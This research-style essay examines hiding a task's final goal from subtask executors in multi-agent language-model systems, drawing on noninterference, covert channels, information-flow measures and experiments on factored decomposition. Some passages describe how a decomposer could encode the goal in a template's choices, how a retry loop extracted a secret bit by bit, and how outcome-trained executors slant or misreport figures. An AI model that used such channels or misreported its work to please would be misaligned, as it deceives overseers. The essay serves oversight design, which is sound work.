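# Hiding the final goal from subtask executors as a way to enforce an approved decomposition

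## Approved plans, executors and the idea of hiding the final goal

Many systems built on large language models answer a hard question by splitting it up. One model call breaks the question into parts, further calls work on the parts, and a last call assembles the answer. Under information isolation, each of the middle calls receives only its own part and the inputs that part needs. This is meant to keep the system to a plan that a person has approved, because a call that isn't given the overall task can't easily complete it some other way.

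The decomposer, which engineers often call the orchestrator or planner, is the model that sees the whole task and writes the subquestions. The overseer is the person or trusted process that decides whether to approve them. The approved decomposition is the set of subquestions, with their order and the links between them, that the overseer has accepted as the way to do the task. Each subquestion goes to an executor, which engineers call a "subagent" or "worker". An executor may be a single model call or an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as search. A recomposer turns the subanswers into the final answer.

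Suppose a company's investment committee asks whether to buy firm F. The overseer approves the decomposer's four subquestions: how fast F's revenue has grown, what debts F must repay within two years, what lawsuits are open against it, and what buyers have paid for similar firms. A different executor answers each one. The recomposer, which unlike the executors is told about the possible purchase, weighs the subanswers and drafts a recommendation. The overseer's approval is useful only if each subanswer keeps its plain meaning. If it does, a committee member who doubts the debt figure can check it against F's accounts without judging the purchase.

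### Grading results and supervising steps

A company could improve this system by grading its final recommendations and adjusting everything until the grades rise, or by judging whether each step is sensible at the time it is taken. The research organisation Ought called these outcome-based and process-based supervision in *The spectrum* (2022). One of its examples was a business adviser much like the committee's. The outcome-based adviser is a neural network that learns to choose trades, product launches and hires from the returns that followed. The process-based adviser imitates choices that look good to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools before the results are known. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two.

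An outcome reward is a training signal computed from the final result, whatever steps led to it. Training on one steadily pushes executors away from their subtasks in an approved decomposition. Suppose the company trains its executors on whether past recommendations made money, and the recomposer habitually gives lawsuits too little weight. Training can compensate by making the lawsuits executor describe each case as more serious than it is, or by making the debts executor report larger debts whenever the accounts mention a court case. Either change improves the recommendations, but after the second, the debt figure no longer measures just F's debts. Ought's illustration was MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because training tunes all of MuZero's networks jointly for reward, that component need not contain anything a person would recognise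 as the dynamics of the game.

There is a good case for grading results, and Ought conceded much of it. It accepted that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had beaten hand-structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Ought's argument for supervising steps applies to tasks where results are unavailable or easy to game. Nobody can train a system on the thirty-year consequences of a policy, for example. If results can be measured, a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. The purchase of firm F has some of both problems. The committee won't know for about five years whether the deal was good, which is too late for most training runs, so the trainers would probably score how convincing the recommendation looks today.

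### A plan in the prompt is only advice

Writing an approved decomposition into a system's instructions is the obvious way to enforce it, but compliance is uneven. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program through which a language model repairs bugs in real software projects. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Three of the four models tended to skip the reproduction test. The fourth, Devstral-small, kept writing the test before the patch even when the instructions placed it afterwards. Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for one model and barely changed it for the others, although all of them fixed more bugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely causes of non-compliance are habits from training,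 the weakening influence of early instructions as the context fills up, and the pull of short-term reward.

Departing from a plan is not always a fault, and executors that cannot depart from a decomposition cannot make up for a poor one. Each model in the study fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, between 4 and 16 per model after the researchers discounted chance variation between runs. Typically, the plan had required a reproduction test, and the model had written a wrong one and got stuck trying to satisfy it. Some of the models may also have seen the right fix in training. An incomplete plan did more harm than having no plan.

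Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models write their own plans and then gave each plan, as text, to an ordinary agent loop that picks one action at a time. In the headline result, 22–45% of runs on three benchmarks carried out the declared steps in order. Individual models ranged more widely, from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a fourth benchmark of web-browsing tasks. Agents followed long plans least often. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Gemma-4-26B kept to 92% of its shortest plans, 5% of those with six or seven steps, and none of those with eight or more. The check was lenient, since it allowed extra actions between the steps. All three models were fairly small and had public weights, so the largest systems may well do better.

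As a remedy, Oota and colleagues used ordinary code, instead of the model, to control the order of the steps. The model selects a type of plan, and the code runs a control loop built for that type, which ensures that the steps happen in order. Task success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on the software bugs. The best type of plan on ALFWorld runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising, so part of the gain there may come from choosing among attempts rather than from keeping to a plan.

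In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for personal assistants with a similar division. A model draws up a graph of subtasks, and a deterministic scheduler runs it. They wanted to prevent what they call pseudo-orchestration, in which the supposed orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a decomposition that anyone could check. Their evidence for this problem comes from an online forum, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

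### What hiding the purpose adds

A scheduler of this sort can guarantee that four calls run in the approved order, but it can't control what happens inside each call. Suppose the debts executor can read the committee's correspondence, and the chair plainly wants the deal. F has a large loan due in 23 months, with an option to extend. Counting the loan and omitting it are both defensible, so an executor that infers which answer the chair would prefer can give that one. A reviewer would struggle to detect the bias because the subanswer is still true on a generous reading.

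The executor could also solve the whole task itself. It might look up the asking price and return a note saying that the debts are manageable and the purchase looks sound. The recomposer may then simply pass on that verdict, even though no overseer approved the steps used to reach it. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train models to be helpful, and being helpful usually includes working out what the asker really wants.

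Isolation blocks both routes by withholding the final goal, which both depend on. The debts executor receives only F's accounts and the question about repayments within two years. A lender, a supplier, a journalist or F's own auditor might ask that question, and some of them would like a low figure and others a high one. The executor therefore can't tell which answer is wanted, and because it doesn't know about the purchase, it has no larger task to solve. Since it cannot work around a plan whose purpose it doesn't know, the overseer does not have to persuade it to follow the plan or catch it when it strays.

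Hiding the final goal, however, changes only what the executor reads. An executor that learnt under outcome reward to understate debts will keep understating them even when it does not know the purpose of the request.

### Factored cognition

The idea is older than language-model agents. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project under way by May 2018, researchers asked whether "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who do not know the big picture could add up to solutions of difficult problems. Their thought experiment began with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. These exclude questions about an unfamiliar branch of physics, because 15 minutes is too short to learn the subject. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes of their own but work so fast that the answers come back at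 once. Ought called this a one-step amplification. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, two levels contain 10,100 of them, and more levels can be added. The researchers wanted to know which capabilities such a tree could reach and which would stay out of reach however large it grew.

Nobody in the tree has time to absorb the whole problem, so the set-up itself keeps workers from knowing the goal. Ought's aim was to collect training data, not to police its workers. The only concrete way it saw to teach machines deliberation was to record people thinking in explicit actions within narrow contexts, train a model to imitate them, and apply that model repeatedly. This was to be a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for building capable AI that stays aligned with what people want. Supervision is more prominent in Ought's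 later tutorial, the *Factored Cognition* primer, which factors tasks to make a language model's reasoning explicit so that people can supervise it more easily.

The word "mostly" matters in Ought's description because every question needs some context. The debts executor must at least know which firm F is. Ought later tried the approach with human participants, which gave some of the first evidence on how much context people can do without.

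### Subagents in current products

Systems that start each worker without the earlier conversation are now common. When OpenAI made subagents generally available in its coding tool Codex, the programmer Simon Willison called the pattern widely supported and linked to documentation for seven products, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor (*Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code normally starts in a fresh context, meaning a new model call whose input contains neither the earlier conversation nor the files the main agent has read. The main agent writes the subagent a message describing the job, and the subagent sends back a summary.

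That is very nearly the arrangement the committee needs, but the engineers had a different reason for it. The first benefit Anthropic lists is keeping exploratory work out of the main conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents* cites "context pollution", where logs and notes bury the useful information, and "context rot", where a model's performance declines as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists isolation, summarising old history and moving tool outputs into files as ways to keep a context short. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* comes closest to a supervisory motive when it advises having a subagent review finished work, since a reviewer that has not seen the discussion does not inherit its assumptions.

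The design depends on why the workers are isolated. Engineers who isolate them to save space have no reason to hide the final goal from them. The main agent can include the goal in the job description, and often should, because background helps the worker. Most Claude Code subagents also load the project's standing instructions, and a variant called a fork inherits the entire conversation. If the committee mentions at the top of its standing instructions that it is evaluating firm F for purchase, the debts executor knows the goal before it starts work.

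An overseer also cannot rely on the boundary staying in place. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommended folding many subagents back into one main agent. In the company's comparisons across several enterprise deployments, a single agent that loads instructions as it needs them frequently beat the subagent design on quality, often at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic would keep subagents where a long context measurably hurts performance, where tasks should run in parallel, or where one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. Four questions about one firm might meet none of these conditions. An engineer following this advice would then merge the executors, and the committee would lose a safeguard that nobody had documented.

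An overseer who wants to rely on isolation therefore needs to know exactly what it guarantees, and how an executor could still learn the goal once the obvious route is closed. The overseer also needs to know what may be lost when executors don't know the goal. For example, if F has a loan due in month 25, the approved question about debts does not cover it, but an executor that knew about the purchase might have mentioned it.

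## Stating what must stay hidden and what that guarantees

Before relying on isolation, the overseer has to decide which facts the executor must not learn, and then find a property of the system that would show the executor has not learnt them. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, separated these two tasks and supplied the standard definition for the second. They envisaged four stages: determine what security a community of users needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They described only the last stage as purely mathematical.

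### What a designer may want to hide

For the committee considering firm F, the first stage produces a list of about five items. The table shows what the debts executor could do with each.

| Hidden from the debts executor | What the executor could do if it knew |
|---|---|
| The final question: should the committee buy F? | Answer that question instead of its own |
| The preferred answer: the chair wants the deal | Leave out the extendable loan due in 23 months |
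| The grader: a second model scores how convincing the recommendation looks | Write for the scorer, with a confident tone and no awkward footnotes |
| The other subanswers: the lawsuits executor has found a large claim | Adjust the debt figure to fit |
| The requester's identity: a committee that exists to buy firms | Infer the final question, and perhaps the preferred answer |

The items overlap, so hiding one may achieve little if the executor can see another. The requester's name alone can reveal the final question. A preferred answer can also leak without the final question, for example if the subquestion ends "we hope this is manageable". Hiding the other subanswers also keeps the executors' errors separate. If the debts executor sees a wrong lawsuits answer and changes its own figure to match, the recomposer receives two mistakes that seem to confirm each other. Some decompositions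 need one subanswer to feed another subquestion, in which case the overseer approves the link and the subanswer becomes a declared input.

Whoever lists the secrets may miss some, so it is safer to list what the executor needs and withhold everything else. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson observed that a cautious customer of an untrusted program grants access only to the items it needs as input or output. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) turns a similar principle into a procedure for designing agents. The designer lists everything each process must read or write, groups processes whose lists largely overlap, gives each group a role, and checks that no role can read or write anything its processes don't need. If the check fails, the designer splits the roles more finely. The debts executor's list would contain F's accounts,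 the two-year window and a place to put the answer. The overseer still needs the list of secrets, because the wording of a subquestion can reveal any of them.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer modelled a computer as a machine whose users issue commands. Each command may change the machine's state, and what a user sees depends on that state. A group of users, G, does not interfere with another user, u, if u always sees the same output after a sequence of commands as after the same sequence with G's commands removed. This requirement, called noninterference, is strict because u cannot find out even that G did anything.

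The strictest policy based on the definition is what Goguen and Meseguer called isolation, under which nothing flows into or out of a group. An executor under that policy could never receive a question. Their "channel control" policy fits better because it lets two groups communicate only through a named set of commands. In the committee's system, the committee and the decomposer form one group and the executor forms the other. The only permitted command sends the executor the approved subquestion with its declared inputs.

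With a language model it is easier to vary the secret than to delete commands, and since models sample their replies, the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let T be the whole task, including everything on the committee's list of secrets. Let q(T) be the subquestion that the executor receives and s(T) its visible surroundings, meaning its instructions, files, tools, tool results and any stored memory. The adapted requirement is:

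If q(T₁) = q(T₂) and s(T₁) = s(T₂), then P(a | T₁) = P(a | T₂) for every possible answer a.

Suppose T₁ is the purchase of F and T₂ is a bank's decision whether to lend to F. If the executor receives the question "What debts must F repay within two years?" with the same accounts in both tasks, it must be equally likely to omit the 23-month loan in either case. Two runs may still differ by chance.

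A fixed model in a truly fresh context trivially meets this requirement. Its weights define a function from input text to a distribution over replies, and the task can affect the reply only through the input. If two tasks produce the same input, they produce the same distribution, however honest or capable the model is. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) make the same assumption in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a small programming language for agents in which the model samples each response from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. The "clear" command empties the conversation. The "fork" command runs a step on a copy of the conversation, so an executor started that way would have the goal in its context, like a forked subagent in Claude Code.

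Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of a version of noninterference for every program in their language, including agents that write and run code. They needed a much longer argument because their programs handle secret and public data side by side. *PACE* (2026), a defence that limits the tool calls of an agent that may have a secret in its context, uses noninterference only as a yardstick. By that standard, two contexts that differ only in the secret should produce outputs that an observer can barely tell apart. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) judged full noninterference too restrictive, because their agent would have to stop making any outwardly visible tool call once it had read something confidential. They prove a weaker property that rules out direct copying but allows an observer to infer something from the agent's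 choice of tools. An isolated executor avoids this trade-off because it never reads the secret.

The proof is easy, but a system can satisfy the requirement while revealing the goal. Suppose the decomposer writes, "We are thinking of buying F. What debts must it repay within two years?" The purchase and the loan now produce different subquestions, so the requirement does not apply to that pair of tasks, and the system still satisfies it. Even a system that pastes all the committee's correspondence into every subquestion would satisfy it. The overseer therefore has to establish separately that tasks with different goals give the executor the same subquestion and the same surroundings.

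"Same surroundings" is a broad condition. A folder named "Project Acquisition" breaks the equality, and so does a web search that returns a news report of the committee's interest in F. The model must also be the same in both cases and stay fixed, because training it on the results of earlier purchases can put the goal into its weights.

### The subquestion as an approved release

The debts question can't be identical for every task, because the executor must learn that the firm is F and the window is two years. Computer scientists call such a deliberate release of information declassification. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, surveys attempts to define when it is safe. Its examples include a program that publishes the average of secret salaries and a password checker, which reveals a little about the password even when it rejects a guess.

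Delimited release, one definition in their survey, suits subquestions well. The designer marks the values that a program may release, and any two secrets that agree on those values must then lead to the same visible result. For the debts question, the marked values are the firm and the window, so any two tasks that concern F and a two-year window must produce the same debts question, word for word, in the same surroundings. A decomposer fails this test if it asks on the committee's behalf, "What debts would a new owner of F have to repay within two years?", because the bank's task agrees on both marked values but produces different words. If the decomposer passes, the property of the fixed model implies that the executor's answers have the same distribution for the purchase and the loan.

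Sabelfeld and Sands sort policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The committee's policy might allow the firm and the window (what) to be released only in the subquestion field (where), after approval (when), and by the overseer's decision (who). A policy that leaves one of these unspecified can fail even if people follow it exactly. Their example is a shop that may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If the attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number. A decomposer that may send unlimited follow-up questions to an executor with a memory could likewise reveal the hidden goal piece by piece.

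According to the survey, approving a value under delimited release also approves anything a reader could work out from it. Suppose the decomposer adds a reference number to each subquestion, and each number corresponds to one kind of goal. An overseer who reads and approves a subquestion containing "reference 7" has approved the release of the goal, although nothing in the text looks objectionable.

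Deleting revealing words is a weak remedy. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scheduling assistant that knows why a person is unavailable and a coordinator that needs only one possible meeting time. If the assistant sends the full pattern of free hours with the word "medical" removed, the pattern may still reveal the reason. Under the paper's protocol, the application's developer supplies a finite set of candidate messages. The software rejects any that don't give the recipient enough to do its job, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. For the debts executor, the candidates might be the question with its full background, with a lightly edited background, and with no background. All three are sufficient, so the software sends the question with no background because it has the lowest estimated risk.

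The method depends on the quality of the candidates and the risk estimates. If every candidate asks which loans fall due when F changes hands, even the lowest-risk one suggests a purchase. Sterling concedes that an architecture backed by formal proofs has a similar limit, since it enforces a bad rule when people specify the rule badly. A proof about the executor can't make up for an overseer who approved a subquestion that reveals the goal.

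### Hidden channels

Approving the subquestion's text does not cover information that travels by other means. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the classic account of these. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- Storage channels are places that one program can write and another can read, such as a temporary file.
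- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which could have data encoded in it.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A program can vary how hard it works the machine, for instance, while an accomplice watches the machine slow down and speed up.

Some of these are very hard to spot. On a system that stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it, a program with read-only permission can still send messages. It opens and closes a file, and a cooperating program checks whether the file is in use. Lampson showed that three such files are enough to send a steady stream of bits.

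In the committee's system, the secret would travel the other way, from the caller into the confined program, but the categories still apply. If the lawsuits executor can leave notes in a folder that the debts executor can read, that folder is a storage channel. The subquestion is the legitimate channel. Covert channels include the order and timing of the calls and the length allowed for the answer. If the decomposer allows 50 words when the committee is buying and 200 when it is lending, the word limit reveals the goal.

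Lampson also proposed rules for closing the channels. A confined program must keep no memory between calls. Ideally it would call no other program, but since that is impractical, it may call only programs that are trusted or are themselves confined. If an executor delegates a search to another agent, that agent must therefore be isolated too. The caller must also determine everything the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels, a rule Lampson called masking. With the direction reversed, the decomposer should not control word limits, file names or timing, and ordinary software should set them to the same values for every task. Where this is too demanding, Lampson's less strict alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

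Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and later work mostly limits its claims accordingly. Costa and colleagues, for example, exclude timing and network packet length from their model. "Same surroundings" therefore means the same only in the respects that someone has checked.

### How much a narrow template can carry

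An overseer who doesn't trust free text could require a template: "What [kind of debt] must F repay within [period], in [currency]?" Suppose the template offers 8 kinds of debt, 4 periods and 2 currencies. It then allows 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 different strings, so each call carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the general rule that a noise-free channel can carry at most the logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, relies on this bound because it holds however much private material went into the choice. By comparison, 20 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry nearly 200 bits.

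A narrow template doesn't by itself keep the executor ignorant of the goal, because six bits may be enough to identify it. If the requests that reach the system fall into 16 kinds, such as purchases, loans, supply contracts and audits, naming one takes only log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The decomposer could encode the goal in the kind of debt and the currency, which have 8 × 2 = 16 combinations, and still choose the period honestly. The executor would have to know the code, which it might have learnt if the two models trained together, or be able to guess it. Anybody could guess the code if, for example, the decomposer asked about debts triggered by a change of owner, and did so only for purchases.

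The number of different strings that the 16 goals actually produce matters more than the size of the template. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* groups secrets that lead to the same output, since an observer of a deterministic program learns only which group the secret is in. If all 16 goals lead to the same debts question, there is one group and no leakage, even though the template has room for 6 bits. Smith measures the risk as the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Suppose the 16 goals are equally likely and produce k different strings. A group of n goals contains the secret with probability n/16, and a guess within it is right with probability 1/n, so each group adds 1/16 to the chance of success and the total is k/16. The chance is 1 in 16 if every goal produces the same string, 1 in 8 if there are two strings, and certainty if there are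 sixteen.

Smith preferred this measure because an average number of bits can mislead. The paper compares two programs that handle a 16-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last three bits. An observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second guesses it correctly one time in 8,192. Yet the first leaks about 2.2 bits on average and the second leaks 3, so the average makes the second look worse. A decomposer that reveals the goal in an eighth of its subquestions is like the first program, and an average would understate the harm.

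Capacity is an upper bound on leakage, and the actual leakage may be far lower. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of checking a guess against a random 64-bit password. The check has two outcomes, so its capacity is 1 bit. But the guess is almost certain to be wrong, so the expected leakage is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The gap can remain large when channels combine. In an example from *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), ten copies of a channel together leak 0.13 bits by Smith's measure, while the bound calculated from capacity is 4.1 bits. A bound well below the 4 bits needed to name a goal can reassure an overseer, but a bound above 4 bits doesn't show that anything has leaked.

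Ten calls through the template can carry up to 60 bits, enough to spell out the word "acquisition", but only to an executor that remembers all ten. If each call starts in a fresh context and the executors share no storage, each executor receives at most 6 bits. For recipients that do remember, one version of Xu and colleagues' protocol keeps a running total. It estimates how much each message adds to the risk that someone infers the secret, and it refuses any message that would exceed either a per-message limit or the budget for the whole series.

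Small leaks can also add up through repetition. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, through which an observer could learn one bit from whether a security check had blocked an attempt. One bit is tolerable, but CaMeL did not track the retry loop around the program, so an attacker could repeat the attempt with variations and extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

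### What perfect isolation leaves open

If the overseer succeeds completely, all 16 goals give the debts executor the same question in the same surroundings, so its answers can't depend on which goal is the real one, though they can still be wrong. Lampson treated leaking and failing to perform as advertised as separate problems, and saw no general technical solution to the second short of certifying the program. Bad output at least leaves evidence that a committee member can check. Isolation makes such checks more informative because the executor receives the same input in tests as in a real purchase. If it omits extendable loans in 5% of tests on these accounts, it will omit them at the same rate when the purchase is real.

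The decomposer and the recomposer both know the goal, and noninterference for the executors does not constrain either of them. A decomposer that favours the deal could ask about debts due within 22 months, which excludes the loan due in month 23. The executor would answer correctly, but the committee would still get a misleading figure. The recomposer could receive four accurate subanswers and ignore the unfavourable one.

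An executor may also guess the goal from general knowledge. Goguen and Meseguer expressly excluded from their approach the problem of people inferring unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have. If 60% of those who ask about a firm's debts are thinking of buying it, an executor that assumes a purchase will be right 60% of the time without any leak. It would make the same assumption when the bank asks, so it can't adapt its answer to the real goal. But if it slants its answers to please buyers, the committee will receive a slanted answer. The goal is easier to guess from the question about what buyers have paid for similar firms, since almost anyone who asks it has a sale in mind. Even then, the executor can't tell whether the buyer or the seller is asking.

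## Answering each subquestion in a fresh context

If the subquestions in a plan are independent, isolating the executors only requires a new model call for each one. In many plans, though, one subquestion depends on the answer to another. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses factored decomposition, which handles these dependencies without showing the executors the whole task. The paper's experiment is still the main evidence that fresh contexts change how a model answers.

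### The procedure

Suppose F makes packaging, and the committee wants to compare it with firms that grow about as fast. The overseer therefore approves a link from the revenue question to the question about sale prices. The system then works as follows:

1. The decomposer reads the whole task and lists the subquestions, leaving a blank wherever one needs the answer to another. The fourth reads, "What have buyers paid for packaging firms whose revenue grew about [answer 1] a year?"
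2. The system sends each subquestion without a blank to its own executor in a fresh context. The questions about revenue, debts and lawsuits can run at the same time.
3. The revenue executor reports growth of 12% a year, and the decomposer writes that figure into the fourth subquestion.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every subquestion has an answer. Here one more round is enough.
5. The recomposer receives the original question and the full list of subquestions and subanswers, and gives the final answer.

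Step 3 weakens the overseer's control. In the 2023 version, the decomposer reads the new subanswers and may then copy, edit or delete any remaining subquestion. This lets it repair a bad question, but the overseer approved only the original list. For example, after reading about a large lawsuit, the decomposer could reword the question about sale prices without anyone approving the new wording.

The alternative is to fix the list in advance and fill the blanks mechanically. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using plans they had checked by hand. One of their questions asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The first call lists the founding members, the second receives that list and names the capitals, and the third picks the northernmost. No call sees the original question. Each blank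 also has a declared type, such as a list of names. If the committee's system accepted only a percentage in the fourth subquestion's blank, the revenue executor couldn't pass a comment about F to the next executor.

### The 2023 experiment

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, which they had fine-tuned on human feedback from the same base model as Claude 1.3. They drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections: HotpotQA (yes/no questions that combine several facts), StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The model answered all 1,200 in three ways:

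- In chain of thought, a single call reasons step by step and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, a single call writes subquestions and answers them one after another, with the original question still in view.
- In factored decomposition, the model follows the procedure above.

The researchers wanted faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Their tests are also relevant to enforcing an approved plan, although that was not their aim. In the table, "shared" and "isolated" refer to the two kinds of decomposition.

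| | Chain of thought | Shared | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change when every worked example has the answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Answers that changed after a step was corrupted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Both kinds of decomposition use subquestions, so comparing them comes closest to showing the effect of isolation alone. Isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with losses in all four collections ranging from 2.0 points on TruthfulQA to 5.0 on StrategyQA. The isolated method was still more accurate than answering directly without reasoning, which scored 79.7% with worked examples in the prompt and 72.8% without them.

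Isolation helped most when the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers added a sentence in which the user said an incorrect option was probably right but asked for the model's view. When the model wrote subquestions in a shared context, it lost more accuracy than with ordinary chain of thought. Separate contexts reduced the loss from 29.1 points to 9.2. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so an overseer reading that reasoning would have had no sign that the suggestion affected the answer.

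These figures give a rough estimate of when isolation improves overall accuracy. Suppose a fraction p of questions come with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none. Accuracy is then 85.6 − 29.1p for the shared call and 81.8 − 9.2p for isolated calls, and the two are equal at p ≈ 0.19. Isolation would therefore help if more than about one question in five carried a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions would probably raise that threshold by helping the shared call.

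For the corruption test, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the later steps, and asked for the final answer again. A committee would want the answer to change. If the debts subanswer goes from harmless to alarming and the recommendation stays the same, there was little point in checking the debts. The isolated method did best, but its answer changed in only 33.6% of cases, while the researchers judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed it. In a related test, they cut the reasoning short, and the isolated method needed more of its reasoning than the others to reach the same answer.

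The recomposer's prompt describes the subanswers as definitely correct and requires it to defer to them entirely, while the shared-context prompt has no such instruction. A recomposer that defers to its subanswers will follow corrupted ones more often and give less weight to a user's suggestion. Some of the advantage on both tests may therefore come from the instruction rather than from isolation.

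The third row of the table shows no clear difference between the three reasoning methods. In this test, the researchers made "A" the right answer in every worked example, then scored only questions with a different right answer. All three methods stayed within three points of their usual accuracy, and the researchers attributed the isolated method's small gain to noise. Accuracy fell 7.1 points when the model answered directly, so any kind of written reasoning seems to have been enough to counter this bias.

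### Where the remaining 9.2 points came from

The executors never received the suggestion, so the remaining loss must have come through the decomposer and the recomposer, which both did. The decomposer could have written subquestions only about the suggested option, or copied the suggestion into a subquestion. Its instructions were to quote passages from the question in full, which makes copying more likely. The recomposer could have favoured the suggested option when the subanswers left the answer uncertain. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not measure these routes separately, but could have done so by removing the suggestion from one call at a time.

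The committee can easily close part of this gap by not telling the decomposer or the recomposer that the chair wants the deal. Both have to know that the question is whether to buy F, but neither needs to know the chair's view, and withholding it would remove a bias that isolating the executors can't.

Another test examined what happens when the decomposer knows the user's views. Users introduced themselves, stated a view on philosophy, politics or language research, and then asked a related question. A model indifferent to the user would disagree about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with isolated decomposition, 5.2% with shared decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as a success, because the model was openly trying to work out what the user believed and answer accordingly. They think isolation helped mainly because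 the decomposer failed to convey the user's views to the executors in its subquestions. A more skilful decomposer might have removed the benefit.

### Subquestions that fail on their own

Some subquestions made no sense without the original question. If the committee's decomposer asked, "How much does it still owe the bank?", the executor would not know which firm or bank it meant. The 2023 prompt allowed executors to reply "Unknown", which is safer than guessing. But the decomposer did not reliably fix such questions, and sometimes repeated one unchanged and got no answer again. With a fixed list, the system could return an "Unknown" to the overseer, who can rewrite the question.

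In other cases every subquestion was clear, but the answers did not resolve the original question. One TruthfulQA item asks when to watch out for vampires, and the right option is that vampires aren't real. The executors reported that vampires do not exist according to folklore, that they are active at night, and that the phase of the moon affects them. The last subquestion combined these claims and asked when to watch out, and its executor answered, "During a new moon". The recomposer then chose the option about dark places. Each executor had accepted the premise of its question, and none could see that the original question was meant to mislead through that premise. The method that answers all subquestions in a shared context also picked a wrong option.

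A subquestion can also reveal the whole task to the executor. One worked example in the decomposer's prompt asks whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and its only subquestion repeats the question word for word. This is sensible if the aim is an accurate answer, and the researchers had instructed the decomposer not to split questions more than necessary. But an overseer who wants to hide the goal has to reject plans like this one, even when they are the simplest.

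### Checking a draft without seeing it

Fresh contexts can also keep a model from repeating its own mistakes. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to check the draft, answer them, and revise the draft. They compared three ways of answering the questions. The joint version wrote and answered them in one call with the draft in context. The two-step version answered them together in a new call without the draft. The factored version answered each question in a separate call.

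| | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, lists of people by profession and birthplace | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Precision, lists from Wikipedia categories | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Most of the gain in precision (the share of listed items that are correct) over joint checking came from hiding the draft. Also giving each question its own call made little difference on one task and lowered precision on the other, though these differences are too small to mean much with only 55 or 56 questions per task. For the committee, this suggests that keeping the draft recommendation away from the executors matters more than keeping their questions apart. On biographies, which had no two-step version, a factuality score rose from 55.9 without checking to 60.8 with joint checking and 63.7 with factored checking.

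The model often got facts wrong in a list but right when asked about them individually. Only about 17% of the people in its draft lists were correct answers, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The debts executor might likewise do better if asked one narrow question than if asked for a full report on F.

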